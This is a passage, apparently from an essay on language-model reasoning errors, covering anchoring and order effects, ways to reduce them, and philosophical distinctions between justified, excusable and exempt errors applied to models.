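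The proof about anchors wrongly assumes that whatever a model attends to must affect its answer. Later layers can discard what earlier ones pass on. For example, a model that answered "7" to every question could attend to an anchor without being influenced by it. Wu and colleagues estimate that a typical model's answer carries at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor, but a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats. In Bose's experiment, anchors had no effect on GPT-OSS-120B's estimates of real facts.

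An unavoidable influence could also be too small to matter. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed the models' probabilities by less than 0.015 on average, whereas removing supporting evidence lowered them by 0.29 to 0.61. The small average gives no sign of a strong general bias, though larger changes might have cancelled out.

Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of ten items would remove order effects, but it would take 3,628,800 runs. By Wu and colleagues' formula, however, averaging over 100 randomly chosen orders reduces the expected remaining error to 0.05 or less, and 2,500 orders reduce it to 0.01, however many items there are. More simply, a program can sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them, so that the input is the same whatever order they arrived in. The model might still favour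 items near the start of the alphabet.

Wu and colleagues found anchoring in 12 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which shows that the bias was common but not that it was necessary. They also tested people, who followed an anchor more strongly when it came before the background information than after it. They report an effect size of 0.52, inside their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and spreads they give imply about 0.79.

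Producing text in order imposes some limits. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that ordinary language models became much less accurate when they had to state the answer before the reasoning, while diffusion models, which can settle the tokens of a reply out of order, stayed accurate. The architecture explains the error here, and the remedy is to let the ordinary model reason first.

### What "excusable" can mean for a model

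Philosophers distinguish a justified belief from an excusable one. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* starts from J. L. Austin's account of how people defend their actions. On that account, justifying an act means arguing that there was sufficient reason for it, while excusing it means admitting that there wasn't but denying that the person deserves blame. P. F. Strawson added exemption, which covers those who lack the necessary capacities, such as infants.

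The line between justification and excuse is disputed. Suppose someone drinks petrol from a glass that they had every reason to think held gin. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath regard the act as justified because it was rational. Littlejohn replies that a good excuse also requires being rational, so being rational can't prove that the person has more than an excuse.

The distinctions between justification, excuse and exemption are useful even though blaming a language model makes little sense. A wrong forecast may be justified if it was the best one available from the numbers in the prompt. An error is excusable if the model has a sound method but something outside that method, such as a limit that cut off the answer, kept it from working. The small model that guesses whether a beagle is a dog is exempt because it has no relevant knowledge to misuse.

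Resource-limited errors are not always excusable. Littlejohn observes that a slip is excusable only if the person took reasonable care. By that standard, miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is excusable if the model had to reply with only a number, but not if it could have spelled out the word.

Thorstad would object to treating limits as excuses. In his view, nobody can be required to reason beyond their abilities, so limits change what it is rational to do. A model that used the best procedure within its limits would have reasoned well, even if its answers broke a law of probability. This disagreement affects how we describe the model, but its answers are equally wrong on either view.

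Timothy Williamson's account of belief suggests a practical test. Dykstra explains in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that Williamson considers a belief excused if it meets only the last of three norms, which is roughly to believe what someone who generally follows the main norm would believe in the same situation. Dykstra disputes Williamson's argument that such a belief falls short of justification, but the test is useful either way. An experimenter can give a reasoner known to be reliable at the task the same question, information and room for working as the model. If that reasoner also fails, the model's error is probably excusable. The people who checked the train questions had no trouble with midnight, which suggests that a model's error there is not excusable in this way.
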